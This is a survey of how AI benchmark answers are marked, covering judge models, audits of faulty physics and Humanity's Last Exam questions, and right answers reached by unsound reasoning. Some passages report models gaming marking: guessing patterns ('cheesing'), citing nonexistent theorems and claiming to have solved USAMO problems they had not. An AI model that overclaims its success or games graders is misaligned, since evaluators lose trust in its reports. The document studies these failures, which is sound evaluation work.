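Marking is harder for a judge model without a reference answer than for a matcher. To mark "9 s" wrong, the judge must work out how long the stone takes to fall, whereas a matcher only compares 9 with 3. Matching works less well when a question has many right answers. If the question asks for a height from which a stone falls for more than 2 seconds, a judge can check any proposed height with one line of physics, while a matcher accepts only the reference answer of 45 m.

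A matcher can also reject a correct answer that is missing from its list of reference answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test about early reading skills, uses three judges from three developers and takes the majority verdict. During development, its makers noticed that many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing from the list. Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026).

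When language models make marking errors, they more often accept a wrong answer than reject a right one. In *SLMJury* (2026), wrong answers marked as right made up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small judges. The right answers they rejected in competition mathematics often used unusual notation. KCSAT-ML used GPT-5, given the reference answer, as its judge and compared it with the rule-based program on the 70,431 responses that the program could read. They agreed on 99.31%. The judge was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements and stricter in 132. KCSAT-ML concludes that the judge did not systematically lean either way, but a ratio of nearly three to one is unlikely to be chance. The effect on the score is small, about 0.3 points.

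Those responses came from models that were simply answering the questions. A matcher might accept wrong answers more often from a model that wrote vague answers or listed several to raise the chance of a match. Chandak and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it.

### How closely the markers agree

Chandak and colleagues measured each marking method against a trusted one with Scott's pi:

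π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of responses on which two markers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If m is the average share of responses that the two markers accept, then Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². Correcting for chance agreement matters because a marker that accepts everything would agree with the correct marks 70% of the time on a model that gets 70% of the questions right.

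For MATH, they used the hardest problems and the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and took the rule-based library as the truth.

| Marking method | Scott's pi on MATH |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
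| Ordinary multiple-choice | 0.26 |
| Option that the model rates most likely as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |

About half the answers were right, so a pi of 0.97 means that the tiny matcher disagreed with the library on roughly 1.5% of all answers. The much larger judge, which had no reference answer, had a pi of 0.72, meaning it disagreed with the library on about 14%.

The pi of 0.26 for multiple-choice measures how closely the model's results on the same questions agreed with and without options, not how often answers were marked wrongly. About 85% of the mismatches were questions that the model got right only with options. Since it got 52% right in free answers, these figures imply a multiple-choice score of about 76% and mismatches on a third of the questions. If the four options had helped only through blind guessing, pi would have been about 0.75.

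GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro have answers in words, which no rule-based program can mark reliably. Two of Chandak's team therefore marked about 800 responses on each test by hand, spending more than a minute on each response. The responses came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The team then compared the methods on the 126 GPQA and 493 MMLU-Pro questions left after filtering.

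The best matchers, among them DeepSeek-V3, agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did, and small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and multiple-choice did worse still. More than 80% of the errors by two strong judges, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, came from accepting wrong answers. Testing 17 models with short answers, including the matching, cost no more than testing them with multiple-choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider.

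These results show that a language model can compare an answer with the reference answer as well as a person can. But the model and the human markers both took the reference answer as given, so the marks could still be wrong if it is wrong. The questions had also been filtered for having one clear answer, so the model and the human markers are likely to agree less often on questions without one.

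### When the chosen letter is misread

Multiple-choice questions have marking errors too, because a program has to find the chosen letter in the response. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people read 1,000 responses from eight small models and note which option each model had chosen. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure much like Scott's pi, to measure how well these readings agreed with those of a program that searches for phrases such as "The answer is".

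The program's agreement with the human readers was 0.979 when the instructions fixed the form of the answer, but fell to 0.843 when the models wrote out their reasoning first. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.970 in the second case. The program found no answer in about 8% of the responses that began with reasoning. It gave the models an average score of 57.6% on a corrected version of MMLU, compared with 60.3% from a language model trained to extract answers. Some responses have no clear answer, such as one that argues for C and ends with "Answer: A", or one that gives the letter of one option and the text of another.

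Test builders also differ in how they handle unreadable answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* passes them to a judge or leaves them out of the score, Epoch AI gives them no points on GPQA Diamond, and MMLU-Pro picks an option at random. If 8% of a model's answers were unreadable and 70% of the others were right, the model would score 70% if the unreadable ones were left out, 64.4% if they counted as wrong, and 65.2% with random picks among ten options. Larger models probably follow the required format more often, but Molfese and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters.

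### An audit of six physics tests

Agreement between markers doesn't reveal faulty questions or reference answers, which only someone who can solve the problems will notice. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to know why leading models scored poorly on physics tests when physicists who worked with the models reported strong abilities. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they had physicists, most of them at Yale, check six tests for faulty questions and reference answers.

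UGPhysics (undergraduate level), PHYBench (up to olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics draw on published exercises and exams. Experts wrote original questions for the other three tests. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, and CritPt has research-level problems. Ansari and colleagues used only questions without images and marked only final answers.

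The reviewers sorted the cases into three groups. A case was a model error if the question and reference answer were sound but the model's answer was wrong, and a marking error if the marker had rejected a right answer to a sound question. If the question or its reference answer was faulty, the case was a fault in the test, whatever the model had answered.

For UGPhysics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and HLE-Physics, PhD students reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, then removed the faulty ones. The model had up to five attempts on PHYBench and HLE-Physics and one on the other two. It passed 252 of the 502 questions, which left 250 for review. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists checked every question they covered, whether or not the model had answered it correctly, and repaired faulty ones where they could. CritPt's official reference answers are secret,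 so the specialists solved its problems themselves.

| Test | Questions before and after | Faulty question or reference answer | Marking error | Model error | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5%, 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0%, 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0%, 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
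| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3%, 87.5% |
| All six | | 194 | 95 | 19 | |

Each score is the average over four attempts, except CritPt's first score, which is Artificial Analysis' average over five.

Of the 308 cases, 19 were the tested model's own errors. Almost all the marking errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based programs. One PRISM-Physics program gave no credit for a diver's depth written as (m/b) ln(1 + (bV₀/m)t), where the reference answer wrote the same term inside the brackets as bV₀t/m. UGPhysics, which combines a program with a language model, had three marking errors. HLE-Physics, which uses a language model with the reference answer, had four. One of those four was on a question about the force between the ends of a stretched polymer. The tested model's formula reduces to the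 reference answer for small extensions, which is the case the question asked about, but the marker rejected it because of its minus sign and extra factor.

The faulty questions often omit a detail that specialists disagree about. One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model of a magnet, to three decimal places. It gives the coupling strength between neighbouring spins as 1 but doesn't give the formula for the energy. Some physicists write that formula with Pauli matrices and others with spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the energies differ by a factor of four. The repaired question states the formula.

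Other faults are plain mistakes. A question in HLE-Physics about the apparent angles between four stars has −√2 as its reference answer, although the quantity is a ratio of two nonnegative numbers. The correct answer is 2 − √2, and the written solution has the right expression until its last line.

### How far to trust the corrected physics scores

The before and after scores are for different sets of questions. On HLE-Physics, the reviewers removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in the run they reviewed. Of the 116 that remained, the model had already passed 104. Its first score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. If none of those came from the removed questions, the same answers would score 95.5/116, or 82%, on the remaining ones. Removing questions can therefore explain the whole rise to 78.7%, and the new score depends on the reviewers being right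 that 43% of the questions were faulty.

On PHYBench, the same calculation gives only 26.5/87, or 30%. The rest of the rise to 90.2% must come mainly from the change in marking, since Ansari and colleagues replaced all the original markers with a language model given the reference answer. Cases like the rope tension are easy to check, so this part of the audit is the most convincing.

CritPt's rise is harder to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 questions that the specialists covered before they repaired any of them. It had scored 32.3% on all 70 questions, which is about 23 questions. Even if all 23 were among the 56, its score on those would have been about 40%. The other 42 points must come from the specialists' own reference answers and from differences in marking and in how the model took the test. Nobody outside the test's organizers can separate these causes, because the official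 answers are secret and only total scores are published. Ansari and colleagues note some independent support from Anthropic, which had experts correct 31 CritPt questions and whose Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected test. But Anthropic also has an interest in high scores for its models.

The choice of which answers to review also favours the model. On four of the tests, nobody reviewed the 252 questions it had passed, so the audit could not find wrong answers that the marker had accepted or wrong reference answers that the model had happened to match. Because the audit covered only rejected answers on these tests, it could only raise the model's score.

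Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56 of them (29%), which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of these disputes, the first two reviewers disagreed only about whether the question or the marking was at fault. In the other 22, one of them thought the model had made the error. The final count for these four tests includes only 12 model errors, so the true share of model errors could be two or three times what the audit found and still be small. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced them.

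On the first four tests, the total of 308 counts only questions the model failed. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, it also counts faulty questions where the model's answer would have earned the mark. The breakdown is cleaner for the 250 failed questions alone, of which 143 were faulty, 95 had marking errors and the model answered 12 wrongly.

Some errors remained after the corrections. In one HLE-Physics question, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

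### Faults in Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI systems for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It ran a literature-search program on 321 questions without images and had independent experts examine the results (Ríos 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the test's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the test, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

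In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions in HLE. Experts and several models examined each question, its reference answer and its worked solution separately. The team found 668 questions sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided.

Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a score. The share of questions whose text or reference answer changed can be estimated from the score gains. On those questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points, compared with 10 points over the whole set of questions without images. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the set. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also give 26%.

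The most common fault in the reference answers was that they were wrong. One computing question was about a method in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word, and it asked how often a word is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The reference answer was a little less than always, on the grounds that different computing routines on a graphics chip give slightly different results. In theory, the word is always accepted, and Zhai and colleagues corrected the answer.

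For about two-thirds of the physics questions that had not passed the first check, the team could not decide whether the reference answer was right. Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, reached a verdict on every physics question that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. They may have had better specialists, or the students may have been too quick to call a question faulty.

The repairs may also have favoured the models. Zhai and colleagues ran leading models eight times on each question to find questions where the models disagreed with the reference answer, and used other model answers as suggestions for repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but a repair that starts from a model's answer is more likely to match the answers models give.

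The test accepted a short-answer question only if leading models failed it, which helps explain why the test has so many faults. This filter removes most sound questions that models can answer, but it keeps almost every question with a wrong reference answer, since a model that solves the problem correctly will appear to fail. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempted questions, of which the models failed about 13,000. If 5% of the 70,000 had wrong reference answers and the models failed all of these, they would account for 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%.

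Scores on the repaired questions fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 36.4% on the whole verified set but 47.5% on the repaired questions, close to the 48.9% scored by the stronger Gemini 3 Pro. Apparently, many of the repaired questions were not very hard and had passed the filter because of their faults.

### Faults in FrontierMath

Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of research-level mathematics problems, even though a program can check the answers exactly. In June 2026, it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose on the corrected version.

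Mathematicians wrote and checked these problems, and a typical one takes a researcher hours to solve. Checking one properly means solving it again, which few people can do and takes about as much work as writing it. Exact marking protects against misreading an answer, but it makes a wrong reference answer more damaging, because an answer must match the reference exactly to earn the mark.

### Why options hide these faults

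Multiple-choice questions are less prone to each of these problems. A letter can't be written in several equivalent forms, so the model could not have lost a mark that way on the rope tension question. The missing spin convention would also matter less if the options for the lowest energy included only one of the two possible values, because the model could then tell which convention the writer meant.

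Wrong reference answers also lower scores less on multiple-choice tests than on short-answer tests. Suppose a quarter of a test's reference answers are wrong and a test-taker can solve every question correctly. With short answers, the test-taker scores about 75%, since a correct solution will almost never match a wrong reference answer. With four options, the right answer to a faulty question is often missing from the list, and a blind guess then adds about 6 points. Picking the option nearest to the correct result may add more. In the environmental science problems of Ran and colleagues, faulty templates likewise lowered scores more when no options were given. Any comparison of the two formats on a faulty test therefore makes options look more helpful than they are.

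But answer options hide faults in a question without removing them. One question in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to travel from its source to a detector and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives neither a speed nor a distance. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the question could not be answered and got no mark. A test-taker who picked a letter at random would have had a one-in-three chance of getting the mark, and nobody could have told from the score that the question was impossible.

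## Correct final answers reached by wrong reasoning

Blind guessing rarely succeeds on a short-answer question, but a test-taker can still find the right number by trying a few small cases, assuming a convenient symmetry or remembering a similar problem.

### A right number without a proof

Here is an invented question in the style of a mathematics olympiad: "One hundred children of different heights stand in a line, tallest first. In one move, two neighbours swap places. What is the smallest number of moves needed to reverse the line?"

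Two children need 1 move. Experimenting suggests that three children need 3 and four need 6. These numbers are 1, 1 + 2 and 1 + 2 + 3, so a test-taker might guess that a hundred children need 1 + 2 + … + 99 = 4,950. This answer is correct, but the test-taker hasn't shown that the pattern continues, or even that four children can't do it in five moves.

Reversing a line of 100 children by swapping two neighbours at a time takes at least 4,950 moves, because every pair of children has to change order, there are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, and each move changes the order of only one pair. Exactly 4,950 moves are enough if each one swaps two neighbours who are still in their original order. A short-answer test would give a correct guess of 4,950 the same mark as this proof. At an olympiad, the proof would earn seven points and the guess at most one or two.

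Other patterns hold for the first few cases and then fail. When straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, and no three lines cross at the same point inside, one to five points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. This suggests 32 regions for six points, but the correct number is 31.

The right answer to one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is much easier to find than to prove. The problem asks for every positive whole number k such that, for all positive whole numbers n, the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients of n is divisible by n + 1. For n = 2 the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, so 2 + 2ᵏ must be divisible by 3, which rules out every odd k. A few more checks suggest that every even k works, which is the right answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark full solutions by 11 models, and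 no model averaged more than 0.3 of the 7 points on this problem.

### Shortcuts that models take

*Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes similar guesses on its benchmark OlymMATH, which includes 200 olympiad-level problems with numerical answers. In one optimization problem, OpenAI's o3-mini assumed that two sides of a figure were equal because the problem looked symmetric, and never showed that this gave the best value. On another problem, the same kind of assumption led the model to answer 3081 instead of 2625. Sun and colleagues did not measure how often models guess.

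Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tried to measure correct answers reached by wrong reasoning on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The shortcuts they list include searching numerically, stopping at the first candidate that fits, and extending a pattern from a few cases. One model's response included the line "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before its proposed answer. In physics, 66% of the shortcuts consisted of guessing the form of a formula and then fitting its constants. In chemistry, 60% consisted of proposing a plausible answer, often from memory, and checking only that it fitted the data.

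Ren and colleagues count a solution as a shortcut if it avoids the reasoning that the question was meant to test, so some of their shortcuts are sound. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested primes near it until it found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues object that the model only matched the product. It did avoid the intended number theory, but the match proves its answer, because a number can be written as a product of primes in only one way.

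### Rules for making answers hard to guess

Test builders have tried to prevent guessing through the form of the answer. Epoch AI designed its FrontierMath problems, whose answers are exact numbers or formulas, to be "guessproof". The guidelines in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) define this roughly, asking for answers that a reader could not realistically guess in several tries without any working. Answers to the CritPt physics problems usually contain a number with several decimals, a large whole number or a complicated formula, according to *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025). OlymMATH asks for a single summary of the solutions, such as their sum, so a model that finds only the obvious solution gets no mark.

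Test writers need a different method to stop test-takers from answering with remembered results. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) points out that changing some parameters in a known physics calculation often gives a new problem whose answer can't be guessed from the old one.

These rules work against blind guesses, but not against a good guess based on some work. The answer 4,950 is a fairly large whole number that nobody would name at random, but a student can guess it after working through three small cases.

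Models can also reach correct answers on the math benchmark FrontierMath by guessing, without all the intended reasoning, which Epoch AI calls "cheesing". Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read the raw reasoning behind 29 attempts by o3-mini in early 2025. Thirteen attempts reached the right answer, and a substantial minority of those involved cheesing. In one, the model made a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. Most of the correct attempts involved no cheesing, so the rule against guessable problems helped but did not fully prevent guessing.

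The form of the answer seems to matter. Ren and colleagues flagged shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, whose answers are mostly formulas, and in 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas, but the two tests also differ in subject.

### Sound reasoning behind right answers in early 2025

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) used 455 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists of 2009 to 2023. Seven evaluators read solutions by five models from late 2024 and early 2025. Each evaluator was a former national olympiad medallist or had or was pursuing a relevant PhD. For problems with a definite final answer, they recorded both whether the answer was right and whether the whole solution was correct.

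| Model | Right final answers | Right answers with a correct solution | Unsound attempts that still gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% | 63% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.8% | 0% | 44% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% | 35% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 28% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, assuming every correct solution ends in the right answer. For o3-mini, 14.3% of 48.3% is 6.9%, so the model solved about 7% of the problems properly. It reached the right answer by bad reasoning on another 41.4%, which is 44% of the problems it did not solve properly. Blind guessing on a four-option question succeeds 25% of the time, and all five models exceeded that rate on the problems they did not solve properly.

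One reason models can reach correct answers to olympiad problems by wrong reasoning may be that the people who set the problems expect to mark the proof, so they don't need to make the answer hard to guess. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of finding all functions f for which f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model tried f(x) = kx, found that it worked and stopped. These are all the solutions, but the model didn't explain why no other function works. The most common fault in four of the five models was citing facts or theorems that were false or did not exist.

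The percentages are less precise than they look. They are consistent with very small counts, such as 1 correct solution among 8 right answers for o1 and 2 among 14 for o3-mini. Adding the smallest counts consistent with the other models' percentages gives about 3 correct solutions among 48 right answers. These counts are too small to rank the models, but they show that most right answers were not supported by a sound argument.

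Petrov and colleagues tested slightly newer models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts marked each solution out of seven points. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 that they added later, averaged 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, although models of this kind matched top human competitors in contests that check only a numerical answer. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, and they often assumed that a pattern in small cases held in general.

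This gap reflects both the difference in format and the greater difficulty of the USAMO compared with the number-only contests. The results of Mahdavi and colleagues are better evidence about format because both of their figures come from the same solutions.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites Mahdavi and colleagues' figures as evidence about frontier models, but newer models write much better proofs. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. The problems were new, and three language models graded the proofs instead of people, so those changes may explain part of the rise since 2025.

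Models still had room to improve on harder problem sets in mid-2026. In *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 earned 65% of the points on 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* directly measures how often a right answer comes with a bad argument, which proof scores alone don't show. It uses 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, excluding multiple-choice questions and questions that needed only recall. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one numbered solution per question, for a total of 237. Physicists read about three quarters of the solutions, two language models examined all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

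Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. The final answer did not depend on most of these errors. In 8 cases the model corrected the mistake or made it in an approach it later abandoned. In 7 the false claim was a side remark, and in another 7 a calculation error did not affect the quantity the question asked for.

Only 2 of the 154 right answers, or 1.3%, lacked a valid argument. One question was about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the frequency of a resonance. The model argued that the amplitude falls, but the frequency also falls, so its answer was right. In the other, the model had to count how many values in a list were below 14. It wrongly treated two of them as equal, but the count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

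The contrast with early 2025 is partly due to the questions. Of the three models' 85 solutions without a valid argument, 83 had wrong answers and 2 (about 2%) had right ones. On the olympiad shortlists, 28% to 63% of such solutions had right answers. The physics questions are therefore much harder to get right by luck, and the models also solve more of them. The labellers knew the reference answers, which may have led them to miss some subtle errors.

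Ren and colleagues report much higher rates for some of the same models. On their harder problems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used shortcuts to reach 21% of their correct answers, compared with 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44% for the older GPT-4.1. The difference comes partly from their definition of a shortcut, which includes valid but unintended methods, and partly from the subject. On physics alone, the share was only about 5% for three of the stronger models.

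The judge in this study, a panel of language models, missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions when compared with PhD-level experts on 300 solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, but that holds only where shortcuts are common. If 10% of a model's solutions were shortcuts, a judge with these error rates would flag about 21% of them all (0.61 × 10 + 0.17 × 90). False alarms are probably rarer in ordinary use, because the sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions and the judge flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems. The true rate for the leading models could still be well below the published one.

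Rates fell steadily through three versions each of GPT and Gemini Pro. They also fell through Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, but rose with Claude Opus 4.8.

### Right reasoning with a wrong last line

Short-answer marking can also give too little credit, as when a student sets up the falling-stone problem correctly but forgets the square root and loses the whole mark.

In *PHYSELITE*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) scored answers and derivations separately for 18 models on 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems. Three language models split each response into steps and scored each step 1, ½ or 0. They judged each derivation directly instead of comparing it with the reference solution, because a physics problem can often be solved in several valid ways.

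| Test-taker | Right answers | Average score for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning students | 48.5% | 65.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 33.7% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.5% | 20.2% |

Every model scored higher for its steps than for its answers, mostly because failed attempts earned partial credit. A response that goes wrong halfway earns half the points for steps and none for its answer. The higher step scores therefore don't show that the models' right answers were well argued, so they are compatible with the olympiad results in mathematics.

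Solutions that went wrong only at the last step were uncommon. They were most frequent for Claude Opus 4.6, at 7.8%, and usually involved a wrong sign, an error in substituting numbers or a faulty final simplification. Weaker models rarely got far enough to make such a mistake.

The same data may also show the opposite problem. Grok 4.2 got 33.7% of the answers right but completed only 21.8% of the problems fully, which apparently means that no step lost marks. If so, at least a third of its right answers included a step that lost marks, though a step can lose half its credit for being incomplete. The absolute scores also need caution, since o3-mini, which could not see the diagrams, did better than GPT-5.2, which could. The students had taken part in the same kind of training that the problems came from, so their scores do not reflect a fresh attempt.

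The demand for a boxed answer can lead a model to give a wrong final answer after correct reasoning. On the USAMO problem about binomial coefficients, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers meet the condition, but then boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute the error to training that rewards a model for a clearly marked final answer.

Long problems leave more room for correct steps to go uncredited when only the final answer is graded. Bartosz Naskręcki analysed 11 attempts at a problem he wrote for FrontierMath, one of the hardest in the set. The solution takes seven steps and ends in one exact large number. Only one attempt got the number, although the 11 together had found most of the steps.

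### When a right answer is good evidence

Let p be the share of questions that a test-taker solves by sound reasoning, and u the chance that an unsound attempt still gives the right answer. If sound reasoning always ends in the right answer, the score is p + (1 − p)u, which is the formula for blind guessing with u in place of 1/k. The share of right answers that rest on sound reasoning is

p/(p + (1 − p)u)

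The table gives this share for two values of u, one close to the value for the physics questions above and one in the range for the olympiad shortlists.

| Questions solved soundly | Hard to guess (u = 2%) | Easy to guess (u = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 68% | 9% |
| 50% | 98% | 71% |
| 90% | over 99% | 96% |

A right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning if the test-taker can solve most of the questions, even when the answers are easy to guess, but if the test-taker can solve only a few, the answers must be very hard to guess. This is why short-answer scores were so misleading on the olympiad shortlists of early 2025, and why they would be less misleading for a model that can prove most of the same problems. It also means that a test is least reliable when it is new and very hard, which is when people pay most attention to the first few points scored on it.

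Some features of a question tend to raise u. When a question asks for the largest or smallest value, an example often suggests the answer without proving that no better value is possible. When a question asks for all solutions, a test-taker can get credit by finding the obvious family and stopping. Famous problems and their close relatives can be answered from memory. A formula that depends on several quantities, or a number from a long calculation with unusual inputs, is much harder to reach without doing the work.

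Testers can also lower u by letting the model decline to answer. Ren and colleagues told three models not to use shortcuts and to say so when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of these instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems and their score fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of right answers that the judge accepted as properly derived rose from 84% to 94%, but the share of all problems solved with an accepted derivation fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. In physics, where few right answers had come from shortcuts, one version of the instructions cut the share solved with an accepted derivation from 26.7% to 20.9%.

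## How full solutions and proofs are marked

Marking the working removes the reward for a lucky final answer and gives some credit to a student who sets a problem up correctly but slips at the end. However, the marker has to judge what each step is worth and whether a gap in the argument matters.

### Three procedures

*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) describes how examiners mark India's national physics olympiad. The marking scheme lists the points for each step, common errors, other valid methods and rules for errors carried forward, so that students don't lose marks again when a later result depends on an early mistake. One examiner reads the whole solution and awards points for the steps it contains. If the scheme doesn't list the student's method, the examiner decides how many points it earns. A second examiner checks the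 marks, and students can ask for a regrade or discuss the points with the examiners.

For each research problem in FrontierScience, a scientist writes a worked solution and a rubric of separate items, and at least two other experts review them. A language model, GPT-5, marks each response using the problem and the rubric. It considers each item in turn, adds up the points and returns a single number. Its instructions are to follow the rubric even if the rubric appears wrong and the response right.

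The third procedure applies to proofs and needs no judgement about the steps. A person or a model writes the claim and then its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every term has an exact definition. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms (basic assumptions) and results already proved. It accepts or rejects the proof, with no partial credit.

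### One solution, two totals

Suppose the falling-stone question has a second part that asks how fast the stone is moving when it lands. A student writes, "The height is ½gt², so 45 = 5t² and t² = 9. The time is 9 s. The speed is gt = 90 m/s." The student forgot to take the square root, and the correct answers are 3 s and 30 m/s.

The table shows the marks from an examiner who allows for errors carried forward and from a model that applies each item literally.

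| Item | Points | Examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses h = ½gt² or another sound route | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Solves correctly for the time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 3 s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses v = gt or another sound route | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives a landing speed of 30 m/s | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The examiner gives full marks for 90 m/s because it follows correctly from the student's 9 s. The model gives no marks for it because the correct answer is 30 m/s. With a pass mark of seven, as in FrontierScience, the solution passes under the examiner's marking but fails under the model's.

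The rubric's author could remove the difference by adding "or ten times the time found in part (a)" to the last item. OpenAI's guidelines for writing rubrics call for independent items, partly to prevent this problem, where a single slip loses points on three items. But when Pathak and colleagues gave their marking model detailed rules on carried-forward errors, it still sometimes applied them differently from the human examiners.

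### When a right answer earns full marks

HiPhO (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 13 physics olympiad papers from 2024 and 2025, with 519 sub-questions. It marks each problem in two ways. First, a rule-based program compares the final answer with the reference answer, and a language model checks again if the program finds no match. Then Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model awards points for steps using the official marking scheme. The problem's score is the higher of the two marks.

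Yu and colleagues say that HiPhO's rule follows human practice, in which a correct answer earns full credit and a wrong one still earns marks for its steps. But human examiners are stricter under a scheme that gives points for each step. The original falling-stone question was worth four points, one of them for the answer. A student who writes only "3 s" earns one point from an examiner and all four under HiPhO's rule. A student who leaves out the ½ and also misreads the height as 90 m gets t² = 90/10 = 9 and answers 3 s, because the two mistakes cancel. That solution also earns four points under HiPhO's rule, although its equation and height are both wrong.

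HiPhO's rule can only raise a score compared with marking by steps alone. When one of the two marks is mistaken, it still keeps the higher one. Huang (2026) objects in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* that this inflates scores if models reach right answers by wrong reasoning. The inflation is probably modest, because 45% of HiPhO's answers are formulas, which are hard to reach by luck. In a rough comparison consistent with this, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 22.7 points under HiPhO's rule on the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) and 21.4 from another team's human markers. The two teams marked different solutions, so part of the gap may be chance.

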